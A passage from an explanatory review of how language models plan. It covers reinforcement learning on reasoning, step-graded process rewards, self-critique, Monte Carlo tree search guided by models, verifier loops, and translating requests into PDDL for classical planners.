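where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the average, and $p_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole text of the answer, including its reasoning. Every token in answers 1 and 4 becomes slightly more likely in its context, and every token in answers 2 and 3 slightly less likely. On a similar task, the model is then a little more likely to try out a move in writing and reject it. Over many updates this can become a habit, because answers that contain such checks pass more often.

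This avoids the problem seen with the path-star graph, because the model continues from its own tokens instead of the correct ones and gets no reward for following the wrong arm perfectly.

But a single grade for a whole answer doesn't separate its good steps from its bad ones. The first two steps of answer 2 were correct, yet the update makes them less likely along with the rest. A pointless remark in answer 1 would become more likely. These effects tend to average out only over many answers. If all four answers fail or all four pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the training tasks can't be too hard or too easy. A valid plan with twenty unnecessary steps also gets the same reward as the shortest one, unless the developer adds a reward for brevity.

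A simpler, related method discards the rejected plans and trains the model to imitate the accepted ones. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) does this with plans that passed the verifier VAL, and the second stage of Lehnert and colleagues' training works similarly.

### Grading single steps

The crude verdict would matter less if each step had its own grade. For planning tasks, a program can work out such grades exactly, as Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, showed. At each state on the way to the goal, their program picks some actions at random and grades them with the help of a classical planner that finds shortest plans:

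| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The action's preconditions are not true |
| 0.25 | The goal is unreachable afterwards |
| 0.5 | The best plan afterwards has to return to an earlier state |
| 0.75 | The action is possible but not part of any shortest plan |
| 1 | The action is part of a shortest plan |

Under these rules, the first five steps of answer 2 would get 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The grades show that the plan went wrong at step 3, when the hand picked up C, although the verifier didn't reject it until step 5.

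Pisano and Navigli graded nearly a million steps from about 15,000 tasks in 11 domains. They used the grades to train process reward models rather than a planner. Process reward models are language models that score each step of a piece of reasoning, and the researchers tested whether theirs could find the first error. They combined the planning data with PRM800k, an existing set of human-graded mathematical reasoning. For a model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the planning data raised the score on planning tasks from 54.6 to 90.8 out of 100. In a domain left out of training, the score rose from 25.7 to 80.7.

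The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On a test that includes physics, medicine and logic, the same model's average rose from 30.9 to 36.8. This is probably the more useful result, because a program can already grade the steps of a PDDL task exactly, but no such program exists for reasoning about medicine. The study didn't test whether the scores would make a model plan better. Its tasks were also short, solvable in about eight steps on average.

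### Self-critique

A model can also check its own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) did this with prompts, without further training. The model first writes a plan. It then receives a second prompt with the rules of the domain and instructions to check each action's preconditions and write down the resulting state. If the model judges the plan wrong, the plan and the criticism go into the next prompt and the model tries again, up to ten times.

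On PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld tasks, this raised the score of the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote among five critiques raised it further to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached when VAL checked its plans.

Most of the improvement came from the wording of the second prompt. On a set of tasks with three to seven blocks, a prompt that asked for a careful evaluation raised the score from 56.1% to 57.5%. A prompt that included the rules and instructions for checking each action raised it to 79.5%. In effect, the better prompt makes the model write out the steps a verifier would follow.

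This may help explain why earlier studies were discouraging. *Governance Records as Supervision* cites work by Stechly and colleagues, who found that self-critique could make planning worse and that the gains came from a reliable outside verifier. In their tests, GPT-4's score on disguised Blocksworld tasks fell from 4% to 0% when it criticised its own plans. Results also depend on the model, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld even with the better method.

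The most common error was accepting a wrong plan, and how much this lowered the score varied between tests. On the main test set, with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 79.5% when it checked its own plans and 92.7% when VAL checked them. On disguised tasks, self-critique with voting raised its score from 22.3% to 37.8%, and VAL did no better, at 37.3%. The model often failed to produce a correct plan at all on these tasks, which checking cannot fix. Newer models do some checking without a special prompt. In the 2026 study by Bohnet and colleagues, for example, a summary of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning describes comparing the plan with the starting state before answering.

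### Showing the model only the current step

This reasoning and checking makes the text longer, so the model has to find the few facts it needs in a growing record. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, keep the record outside the model. Their structured context window is a memory divided into blocks, each containing everything needed for one instruction. The model reads one block at a time and writes new instructions, any actions to take, and a pointer to the next block.

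In the Tower of Hanoi, the model might receive only the instruction to move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3, which it replaces with the three smaller instructions of the standard recipe. The model is trained by next-token prediction on pairs of such instructions and their correct outputs.

Results were almost perfect on problem sizes seen in training. Small models trained from scratch solved every test task in Blocksworld with 5 to 40 blocks. A model also solved the Tower of Hanoi with every number of disks up to 20, using a version of the method that needs no pointers because it always takes the top instruction from a stack. The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The much larger models in the Apple study began to fail at seven or eight disks.

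The models don't solve Blocksworld tasks with more blocks than they saw in training, and the procedure fails if even one block's number is replaced with an unfamiliar one. Futuhi and Sturtevant explain that a model trained from scratch has never learned what the new tokens mean. A model with ordinary pretraining might do better, but they leave that to future work.

For Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers also included the solution procedure in the training data, so the model never had to choose between alternatives. Their maze experiment comes closer to planning. A model learned depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. It failed in only one of 150 searches in the largest mazes, but those mazes had no loops, and the model did not generalise to open maps.

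### What Google has disclosed about Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode of Gemini that uses more computation to answer a question. Google calls its method parallel thinking: the model develops several ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Google also trained the model with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

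In a chart published by Google DeepMind (2026), Deep Think's scores on olympiad-level mathematical proofs rose steadily with test-time compute, reaching about 90% for the January 2026 version. That version also scored higher than the July 2025 version across the chart, so extra computation while answering cannot fully explain the improvement.

The latest version of Deep Think with published scores seems to be Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, from February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two also belong to different model generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Deep Think mode. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which became available in November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

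Google does not appear to have published how many lines of reasoning Deep Think runs, how it chooses among them, or whether a separate model or program scores them. It also hasn't said whether the training included planning tasks. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how much of Deep Think's performance comes from reinforcement learning and how much from making more attempts. There also seem to be no published PDDL results for Deep Think, and its results on mathematical proofs and abstract puzzles are only indirect evidence about planning.

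## Tree search guided by a language model

Google has published few details of Deep Think, but it has said since 2023 that it wants Gemini to use methods from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2023, TechSpot reported that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said Gemini would combine the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. This was meant to add planning and problem-solving.

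In the 2024 interview *Demis Hassabis*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether language models could have a tree search on top of them. Hassabis replied that such search was "kind of missing from our current large models" and that large models probably wouldn't be enough without it. In *From games to biology and beyond* (March 2026), he wrote that Gemini's world models (which predict how a situation changes after an action), AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools would together be critical for artificial general intelligence.

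Hassabis also wrote that the latest Gemini models already use some of AlphaGo's techniques, but he didn't say which ones. AlphaGo relied on reinforcement learning as well as tree search, so his statement could be true even of a model that never runs a tree search.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

AlphaGo's search method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The tree starts at the current state, and each branch is an action that leads to a new state. The full tree would be far too large, so the program grows only the promising parts, usually by one state at a time. Each round, or simulation, has four steps:

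1. **Select.** Starting from the current state, follow the action with the best score at each state until the path leaves the tree.
2. **Expand.** Add the new state to the tree and list the actions possible there.
3. **Evaluate.** Estimate how good the new state is, for instance as a probability of winning. Simple versions play random moves to the end of the game, while AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero uses a neural network.
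4. **Back up.** Include this estimate in the average value of every action on the path, and raise each action's visit count by one.

After a set number of simulations, the program usually plays the action it has visited most often. In a two-player game, it also has to switch the point of view at each level, because a state that is good for one player is bad for the other.

The score in the first step decides where the computation goes. For an action $a$ in a state $s$, it is

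$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the action's average value so far, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability that a trained model gave the action before any search. $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the action, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to all actions in that state, and the constant $c$ sets the weight given to exploration.

Suppose $c = 1$ and the program has made 12 visits, 10 to move A and 2 to move B. Move A has an average value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.6, so it scores $0.50 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{12}/11 \approx 0.69$. Move B has an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.4, so it scores $0.55 + 0.4 \times \sqrt{12}/3 \approx 1.01$. The program searches B next, mainly because B has had only two visits. If the next three visits to B each return a value of 0.3, B's average falls to 0.40 and its score to about 0.66. A now scores 0.71, so the search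 goes back to A.

Unlike A*, MCTS cannot guarantee an optimal plan after a limited number of simulations, but it can work with rough estimates because it averages many of them. It therefore suits a language model, which can supply both the probabilities and the values.

### DeepMind's board-game study

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tested this combination at Google DeepMind in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer with Gemini's architecture on nothing but text records of games, so it can't hold a conversation. The games were chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

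Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position, the legal moves and a win probability for each move. For chess, it learned this from 3.1 billion positions with values from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Even on randomly generated boards that would never occur in a normal game, it gave the correct next position 99.6% of the time.

In external search, an ordinary program runs MCTS and calls the model once for each new state. The program uses the model's win probabilities for both $P$ and the value to back up. The model also replaces the game engine by working out the new position and its legal moves. If its output doesn't follow the required format, the program marks that state as one to avoid.

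The chess opponents included Stockfish at eight strength settings, with two seconds of search per move. Over 14,689 chess games among all the programs, playing strength rose steadily with the number of simulations:

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating (Elo) | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
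| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling added about 50 rating points on average. With 2,000 simulations, the model was slightly stronger than Stockfish at its second-highest setting (3191) but well below the highest (3474). The researchers describe this as grandmaster level but warn that their scale is anchored to ratings from fast games between chess programs. A model that takes twelve minutes per move could not play at that speed.

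Search with 500 simulations also raised the model's rating from 98 to 445 in Connect Four and from 713 to 1048 in Hex. Each game has its own rating scale, and part of each gain came from a better way of reading the model's win probabilities. In Hex, a game engine had to supply the positions and legal moves because the model had not learned to track them well enough.

Most of the strength in chess came from the model. Plain MCTS with random playouts and 100 simulations had a rating of 805, against 2923 for the model without search. Almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of the test games were in the training data, so memorised positions don't explain the model's strength. But the training values came from Stockfish, a search program, so the model's quick judgements already reflected the results of a great deal of search.

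In internal search, the model writes the tree into its own text instead of using an outside program, as in the experiments by Lehnert and colleagues with A\*. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how many moves to look ahead. The model works through the branches one by one, assuming that each player will choose their best move, and carries the results back to the start. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after looking one move further, it found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move.

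The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it wrote longer text. The researchers tested only small trees, up to four moves wide and two deep. They stopped games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions.

Both kinds of search depended on a huge number of positions that a strong program had already evaluated. Schultz and colleagues say it is still an open question how to get good value estimates for general conversation.

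### When there is no list of legal moves

DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1 but abandoned it, partly because text has an exponentially larger search space than chess, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, while a language model may choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, so two tokens already allow ten billion combinations. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each state, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that this limit could leave the model stuck with an answer that was better than similar ones but still not good.

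A common remedy is to make each branch a longer piece of text. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses MCTS during training, treats 256 tokens as one step, so an answer of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 steps deep. Longer steps made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) applies MCTS to operating a computer with mouse and keyboard, where a program can click on any pixel. The system uses a language model to propose up to five actions in each state and discards near-duplicates, such as two clicks a couple of pixels apart on the same button. Allowing more than five added little. On long tasks, grouping five actions into one step improved the results, but grouping seven made them worse, probably because the system had fewer chances to correct a mistake.

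With GPT-5.2 as the language model, Agent Alpha completed 77.29% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. The best earlier system it was compared with completed 72.58%. The number of possible actions is therefore manageable when a model can generate a few sensible ones, but the search can't find a good action that the model never generates.

### Predicting what an action will do

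Tree search also requires knowing where each action leads. PDDL tasks and board games have exact rules for this, but a website or a kitchen doesn't. Agent Alpha instead carries out the actions and observes the results. To try a different branch, it has to restore an earlier state of the computer, and errors in doing so are one of its main causes of failure. This method would also work poorly for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

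The alternative is a simulator. *V-VLAPS* (2026), which plans robot actions with MCTS, notes that MCTS has worked best where a reasonably accurate simulator exists. Where there isn't one, a language model can serve as the simulator by predicting the next web page, terminal output or user reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) review many such systems in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*. In some structured text environments, trained models predict a single step with about 99% accuracy. But at that rate, if errors are independent, only 82% of 20-step predictions and 61% of 50-step predictions would be free of mistakes.

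Web pages are harder because each one can take thousands of tokens to describe, while a click may change only a few elements. Some systems therefore predict only the change, which uses fewer tokens and works well for short plans. But in one comparison that the survey describes, predictions of changes lost accuracy faster than predictions of full pages as the plans got longer.

A language model can also write the simulator as a program, which applies its rules the same way every time. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games, and it wrote Python code for the legal moves and their effects. Automatic tests compared the code with the records, and Gemini corrected it until the tests passed or it ran out of attempts. MCTS then used the finished simulator to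 choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

The researchers compared this system with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves on ten games, four of which they had invented. The system with search did at least as well in nine. In the five games without hidden information, it clearly beat Gemini and played about as well as MCTS with the true rules. So the same model was more useful for writing a simulator than for choosing moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and the result may differ for newer ones.

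The method was weaker when the rules were complicated. For the card game gin rummy, the code still failed roughly a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to Gemini. The system did well against Gemini in that game only because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) has since trained smaller models to write such simulators.

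Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a simulator is good enough for planning. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game whose tie-break rule decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A simulator without this rule could pass every test on random games, and it was right about at least 98% of the states that came up in search. But a program that planned with this simulator won 40.4% of its games against one that used the true rules, while two programs that both used the true rules split their games almost evenly.

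If a random game triggers a rule with probability $r$, then $N$ random games all miss it with probability $(1-r)^N$. For this rule, five games would miss it 88% of the time and 100 games about 8% of the time. More examples didn't repair the simulator either. The models Aguilar Martín tested, all from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, turned the written rules into code correctly but did not work out the missing rule from the records. Testing on well-played games is more promising. In a second game, which he designed to show the problem, replacing one of 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the error.

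Google DeepMind is also developing simulators that generate pictures and sound. The latest is Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) describe in *Genie 4* as a real-time simulation that Gemini models can steer. Google doesn't appear to have published results from a tree search that uses it.

### Judging an unfinished plan

Even with a perfect simulator, MCTS needs a way to estimate which states are worth exploring. Stockfish could provide billions of reliable values for chess positions, but no comparable program exists for half-written essays or business plans. The difficulty of estimating these values was DeepSeek's other reason for giving up on MCTS. DeepSeek had planned for the search to produce better answers, which would train a better value model, which would guide a better search, but it found the value model too hard to train for this cycle to keep improving the system.

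A poor value model harms a search more than its average error suggests, because a search that favors high values tends to find the states that the model overrates. Suppose only one of a thousand candidate plans is valid, and an evaluator accepts every valid plan but also 1% of the invalid ones. It would accept one valid plan and about ten invalid ones. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that more search can lower accuracy when the evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness. Where a program can check final answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, studies often find gains of 10 to 40% over a single direct answer.

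Agent Alpha reduces the problem by having the language model compare the possible next steps side by side instead of scoring each one separately. With GPT-5-mini as the language model, this raised its success rate from 57.96% to 64.27%. A change to the back-up step mattered more. The program completed 45.42% of the tasks when it averaged the values along a path, as standard MCTS does, and 64.27% when it kept the highest value found so far. Keeping the highest value makes sense when there is no opponent, because one successful route is enough, even if the routes around it fail. It also makes the search more vulnerable to a single overrated state, so the result may not carry over to tasks where the evaluator is less reliable.

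### The cost of each step

MCTS on a simulator written as code can run without calling a language model. But when the model has to suggest actions or judge states, each new state usually takes at least one call. In OSWorld, Agent Alpha with GPT-5-mini averaged 1,116 seconds per successful task, while Agent S3, which makes three complete attempts and keeps the best, averaged 313 seconds. Agent S3 completed 54.29% of the tasks, about ten percentage points fewer than Agent Alpha. Some of that gap may come from the extra computation rather than the tree, since Agent S3 didn't have as much time. Running several branches at once makes the search faster but doesn't reduce the total work.

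Tree search takes a lot of computation, but Hassabis said in 2024 that a better model needs less search. He estimated that traditional chess programs examine millions of positions per move, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster a few hundred. The board-game results fit this, since a few hundred simulations were enough for very strong play. Wei and colleagues recommend saving tree search for hard problems, because a large amount of computation brings little benefit on easy ones.

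Reasoning models such as R1, which DeepSeek trained without MCTS, have also reduced the need for a separate search program, because they can try out and reject actions in their written reasoning. However, nothing forces these models to explore alternatives systematically or to keep an accurate record of the ones they have tried.

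## Checkers and classical planners working with a language model

A classical planner explores alternatives systematically and keeps an exact record of the states it has reached. But it needs the task in a formal notation such as PDDL, which few people can write. A language model accepts ordinary English but can make a mistake at any step. Researchers have combined the two in four main ways. The model can propose plans for a verifier to check, translate a request into PDDL for a planner to solve, choose actions one at a time in a simulator, or write the heuristic that guides a planner's search.

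### Proposing plans for a verifier to check

Subbarao Kambhampati leads the Arizona State University group that built PlanBench. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop between a model and a set of critics:

1. The model receives the task and writes a complete plan.
2. The critics check it. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, which the verifier VAL can do for PDDL tasks. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models themselves.
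3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.

The feedback can be a bare "no", one error, a list of every error, or a suggested correction.

VAL never accepts an invalid plan, so any plan that leaves the loop is valid for the formal task. But the loop succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a valid plan. In the group's experiments, up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL raised the score to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. On disguised Blocksworld tasks, the score reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything plausible.

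Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on tasks it can solve. They prefer the loop because critics can also check things that are awkward to express in PDDL. They tested the loop on travel requests, with critics checking things like the budget and the variety of attractions. It did about six times as well as earlier methods, but the best of those had succeeded only 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so most requests still failed.

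### Translating a request into PDDL

A model can also leave the search to a classical planner. The model writes the task file, and sometimes the domain file, from a description in English. The planner then finds the plan, so the model doesn't have to look ahead.

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) built PDDLCoder, a system that writes both files, runs a syntax checker and a planner on them, and edits them when something goes wrong. They tested its plans in a simulator with the true rules, which the system could not consult. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 95 of 106 tasks. The same model solved 79 when it wrote the plans directly, and 48 with NL2Plan, the better of two earlier translation systems. Translation therefore beat direct planning only when the system could test and repair its files flexibly.

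PDDLCoder's advantage over direct planning was clearest on large tasks. Direct planning failed on every task with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the task with the most objects. But PDDLCoder used about 173,000 input tokens per task, compared with 2,500 for direct planning.

PDDLCoder failed on 11 tasks. In two of them, the planner found no plan. In the other nine, it found a plan that then failed in the simulator. Those files had passed the syntax check, and the planner had solved the task they described, but in most cases it was probably the wrong task. (A language model also converted each plan into the simulator's format, which caused a few errors of its own.)

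### A valid plan for the wrong task

The three-block task, where A starts on B and the goal is to have B on A and C on B, shows how this happens. Suppose a person explains that the hand can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it, but the model leaves this out of the action:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?x))
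               (not (clear ?x)) (holding ?x)))
```

The only thing missing is `(clear ?x)` in the precondition. If the other actions are the standard ones, as printed in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a planner can now return this plan:

1. Pick up B, with A still on top of it.
2. Stack B on A.
3. Pick up C.
4. Stack C on B.

No action deletes the fact that A is on B, so in the final state A is on B and B is on A. Both goal facts are true, and every precondition held when its action was carried out, so VAL would accept the plan. It is also two steps shorter than the real solution, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan would always choose it.

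Let $V(F)$ be the set of valid plans for the formal task and $V(T)$ the set of plans that would work for the task the person meant. A sound verifier guarantees that an accepted plan is in $V(F)$. The plan is certain to work only if

$$V(F) \subseteq V(T).$$

Dropping a precondition can only add plans to $V(F)$, including impossible ones, while adding an unnecessary precondition can only remove plans. If the planner then finds no plan, the failure is visible. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery task in which the model omitted the fact that two places were connected. The truck couldn't move, so the planner reported failure, and the system could add the missing fact.

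Laule and colleagues saw the more dangerous kind of error in a domain where a robot sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The description did not say that a ring underneath another can't be moved, and models often produced plans that moved one. To catch such errors, PDDLCoder has a second language model compare the plan with the original description, without seeing the PDDL. Laule and colleagues found that this review raised the success rate in the ring domain from 40% to 93.3%. But because the reviewer is also a language model, it can't guarantee that the plan is right. A forgotten preference, such as delivering a fragile parcel last, would be even harder to notice, because the plan would run without any visible fault.

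### How often the translation is right

Translation can be very reliable when the domain file already exists. Saraiva and Kirste replaced PDDL text with tool calls in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, a study for a 2026 workshop at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. The model declares objects, starting facts and goals, one at a time or in batches. A separate program stores them and rejects any that don't fit the domain, such as a fact about an object that doesn't exist.

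Two fairly small open models, Qwen 3.5 122B and GPT-OSS 120B, were tested on 2,550 tasks from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. Between 98% and 100% of the formal tasks were exactly right, and 99% to 100% of the plans were valid for the true task. Qwen got six formal tasks wrong and GPT-OSS got 15 wrong, and the error rate did not clearly rise on larger tasks. When the models wrote PDDL directly, they got 7.1% and 5.5% wrong.

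The researchers made the test easier by supplying the rules of each domain and generating the descriptions from templates, so the models never had to interpret a vague request. The storing program also can't tell when the model has left out a true fact or added a false one that fits the domain. Most of the remaining errors were missing or extra starting facts.

Jiang and colleagues' NL-PDDL-Bench also supplies the domain and uses templates. It covers 13 domains with up to 40 objects, and the models are much smaller, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Without extra training, the planner could solve only 10 to 38% of the well-formed task files the models wrote. Training on correct examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 9.7% to 80.1%, and up to five rounds of repair added just 0.6 points. GPT-OSS-20B ended with almost the same rate it started with. At 40 objects, the planner could solve only about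 42%, even with repair. The smaller models probably explain much of the gap between these results and those of Saraiva and Kirste, so the two studies don't show how much tool calls contribute to it.

New domains are a harder test. For *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 by hand. They gave nine models the types of object and the kinds of fact, and asked them to write the actions. They counted a model's domain as equivalent to the original if the plans they generated from each also worked in the other. GPT-5-mini did best, with 5 equivalent domains out of 16, although nearly all its files had correct syntax.

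This standard is stricter than most users need, since a slightly wrong domain can still give a working plan. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But on the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was overly permissive rules, which a planner can't detect.

A second benchmark suggests a reason. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, compared three translation methods on about 100 domains. After up to three corrections, the checker found no errors in 87 to 93% of the files. But the preconditions scored only 57 to 64 out of 100 for agreement with the originals, while the effects scored 61 to 70. The researchers think this is because people usually say what an action does and leave its preconditions unstated. For example, someone explaining how to stack blocks is unlikely to mention that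 the hand must be empty.

The difficulty may not extend to every formal language. In *ASP-Bench*, Szeider (2026) tested a system that translates problems into answer set programs, a form of logic programming, and revises the programs using feedback from a solver. It solved all 128 problems. But some requests can't be translated. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals and deliberately includes 45 that PDDL cannot express, so a good translator also has to refuse such goals.

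### Choosing actions in a simulator

When the formal task is already correct, a model can work through it one action at a time. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the PDDL files and seven tools, which let it load the task, view the current state, list the possible actions, carry one out, return to the start, review its past actions and check a finished plan. The simulator tracks the state, so the model only has to choose what to do next.

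Using the simulator helped surprisingly little. With three minutes per task, the model solved 68 of 102 Blocksworld tasks this way, and 65 when it wrote complete plans and started afresh each time a validator rejected one. The researchers ran each task only once, so the difference of three tasks could easily be luck. Using the simulator also took 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task as writing complete plans. Fast Downward solved 87 tasks.

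On six tasks, the model stopped early because it had wrongly or prematurely concluded that no plan existed. It solved four of those six when it wrote complete plans instead. Göbel and colleagues point out that the simulator confirms that an action is possible but does not show whether it brought the goal closer. By contrast, a failing test shows a programmer that something is wrong and often where. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, but have not tested this.

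Acting step by step can even produce worse results than submitting a complete plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) described 50 tasks in prose and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it submitted a complete plan, but only 40% when it acted through tools and one impossible action ended the attempt. Acting should in principle be no harder, because the system could write the same plan first and then carry it out, but the systems mostly acted without first looking at the current state.

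They also recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. However, the four models included the small and fairly old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and Göbel and colleagues tested only one small model, so we can't infer much from either study about what frontier models would do with a simulator.

### Writing a heuristic for the planner

A heuristic estimates the distance to the goal, which the simulator cannot do, and a language model can write one as a program. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tried this on eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, before they compared frontier models with classical planners.

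The model receives the domain file, two example tasks, and heuristics for two other domains as a guide. It writes 25 heuristics in Python. A program tests each one with greedy best-first search on 99 training tasks and keeps the one that solves the most. The planner then uses this heuristic for every new task in the domain, without calling the model again.

DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 test tasks, while the widely used FF heuristic, which is based on delete relaxation, solved 243 in the same planner. The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks compared with 29. R1's heuristics did much better than FF in Blocksworld (66 tasks against 24) and Spanner (70 against 30), but worse in Floortile (4 against 10). Generating all 200 heuristics cost about six dollars in total, and 8.5% of them crashed on every training task. *Successor-Generator Planning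 with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies a similar method to tasks with numbers, and in many cases matches the leading planners for such tasks.

The model's mistakes do less harm here than in translation, because the search only applies actions that the rules allow. A bad heuristic can slow the search down or make it miss a plan, but can't make it return an invalid one. The method needs a correct domain file and a set of training tasks, so it suits an organisation that solves many tasks of the same kind better than someone with a single request.

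### What remains of the claim that models can't plan

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can help with planning but can't plan or check plans by themselves. One main reason was that GPT-4, the best model in their earlier tests, produced a valid plan only about 12% of the time. Scores fell further when they disguised the names in the problems, which suggested that models were retrieving plans from training text. Their other main reason was that a system that takes the same time to produce every token cannot, they argued, be reasoning in a principled way.

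"LLMs can't plan" is now wrong as a general statement. The first reason for it no longer holds for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the best classical planners on new tasks, and disguising the names lowered its score only slightly. The second reason applies mainly to models that answer immediately. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude step-by-step reasoning in a footnote because they count it as a change to the original prompt or training, but reasoning models can use it to spend more computation on longer tasks.

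Their claim about checking was also too strong, since self-critique clearly raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score. But checking plans with VAL raised it further on ordinary Blocksworld tasks, and only an outside verifier can guarantee that a plan is valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures show that frontier models still need one. Better models should also make the loop more useful, because they produce valid plans more often.

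The warning that calling tools is not the same as planning also fits the simulator results, but only for weaker models. Their view that translation is too limited a role for a language model has held up, since models write heuristics well. They objected to translation because formal languages can't express everything and search can take too much computation. The 2026 benchmarks show a different problem, that the translated rules are often wrong.

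LLM-Modulo doesn't avoid this problem. VAL also needs a domain file, and if that file lacks a precondition, VAL will accept impossible plans, just as a planner will produce them. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model help draft the domain and a human expert correct it, once per domain, while users help fill in the details of each request. People would still be needed if the model planned better, because a verifier can check a plan only against the rules it has, not against what the person meant.

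## What a model's written reasoning shows about its planning

A verifier can confirm that a plan works, but it can't show how the model found it. A reader could see how the model planned if its written reasoning accurately recorded the computation. In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in this way. The figure of about 47 reasoning tokens per plan step comes from their study.

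### DeepMind's Blocksworld study

The researchers built four series of Blocksworld tasks. In each task, Gemini has to reach target blocks that other blocks may cover, and in three of the series it also has to stack the targets into a new tower.

- **High Towers** always has 12 towers and one target, but the towers grow from 8 blocks to almost 1,000.
- **Harvest** has towers of 5 to 8 blocks with one target in each, and the number of towers grows from 4 to 207.
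- **Interleaved Harvest** puts two targets in each tower.
- **Grand Challenge** increases the number of towers, their height and the number of targets together.

Gemini received the PDDL text and one solved example. The facts were in random order, so it had to combine separate lines to work out which blocks formed a tower.

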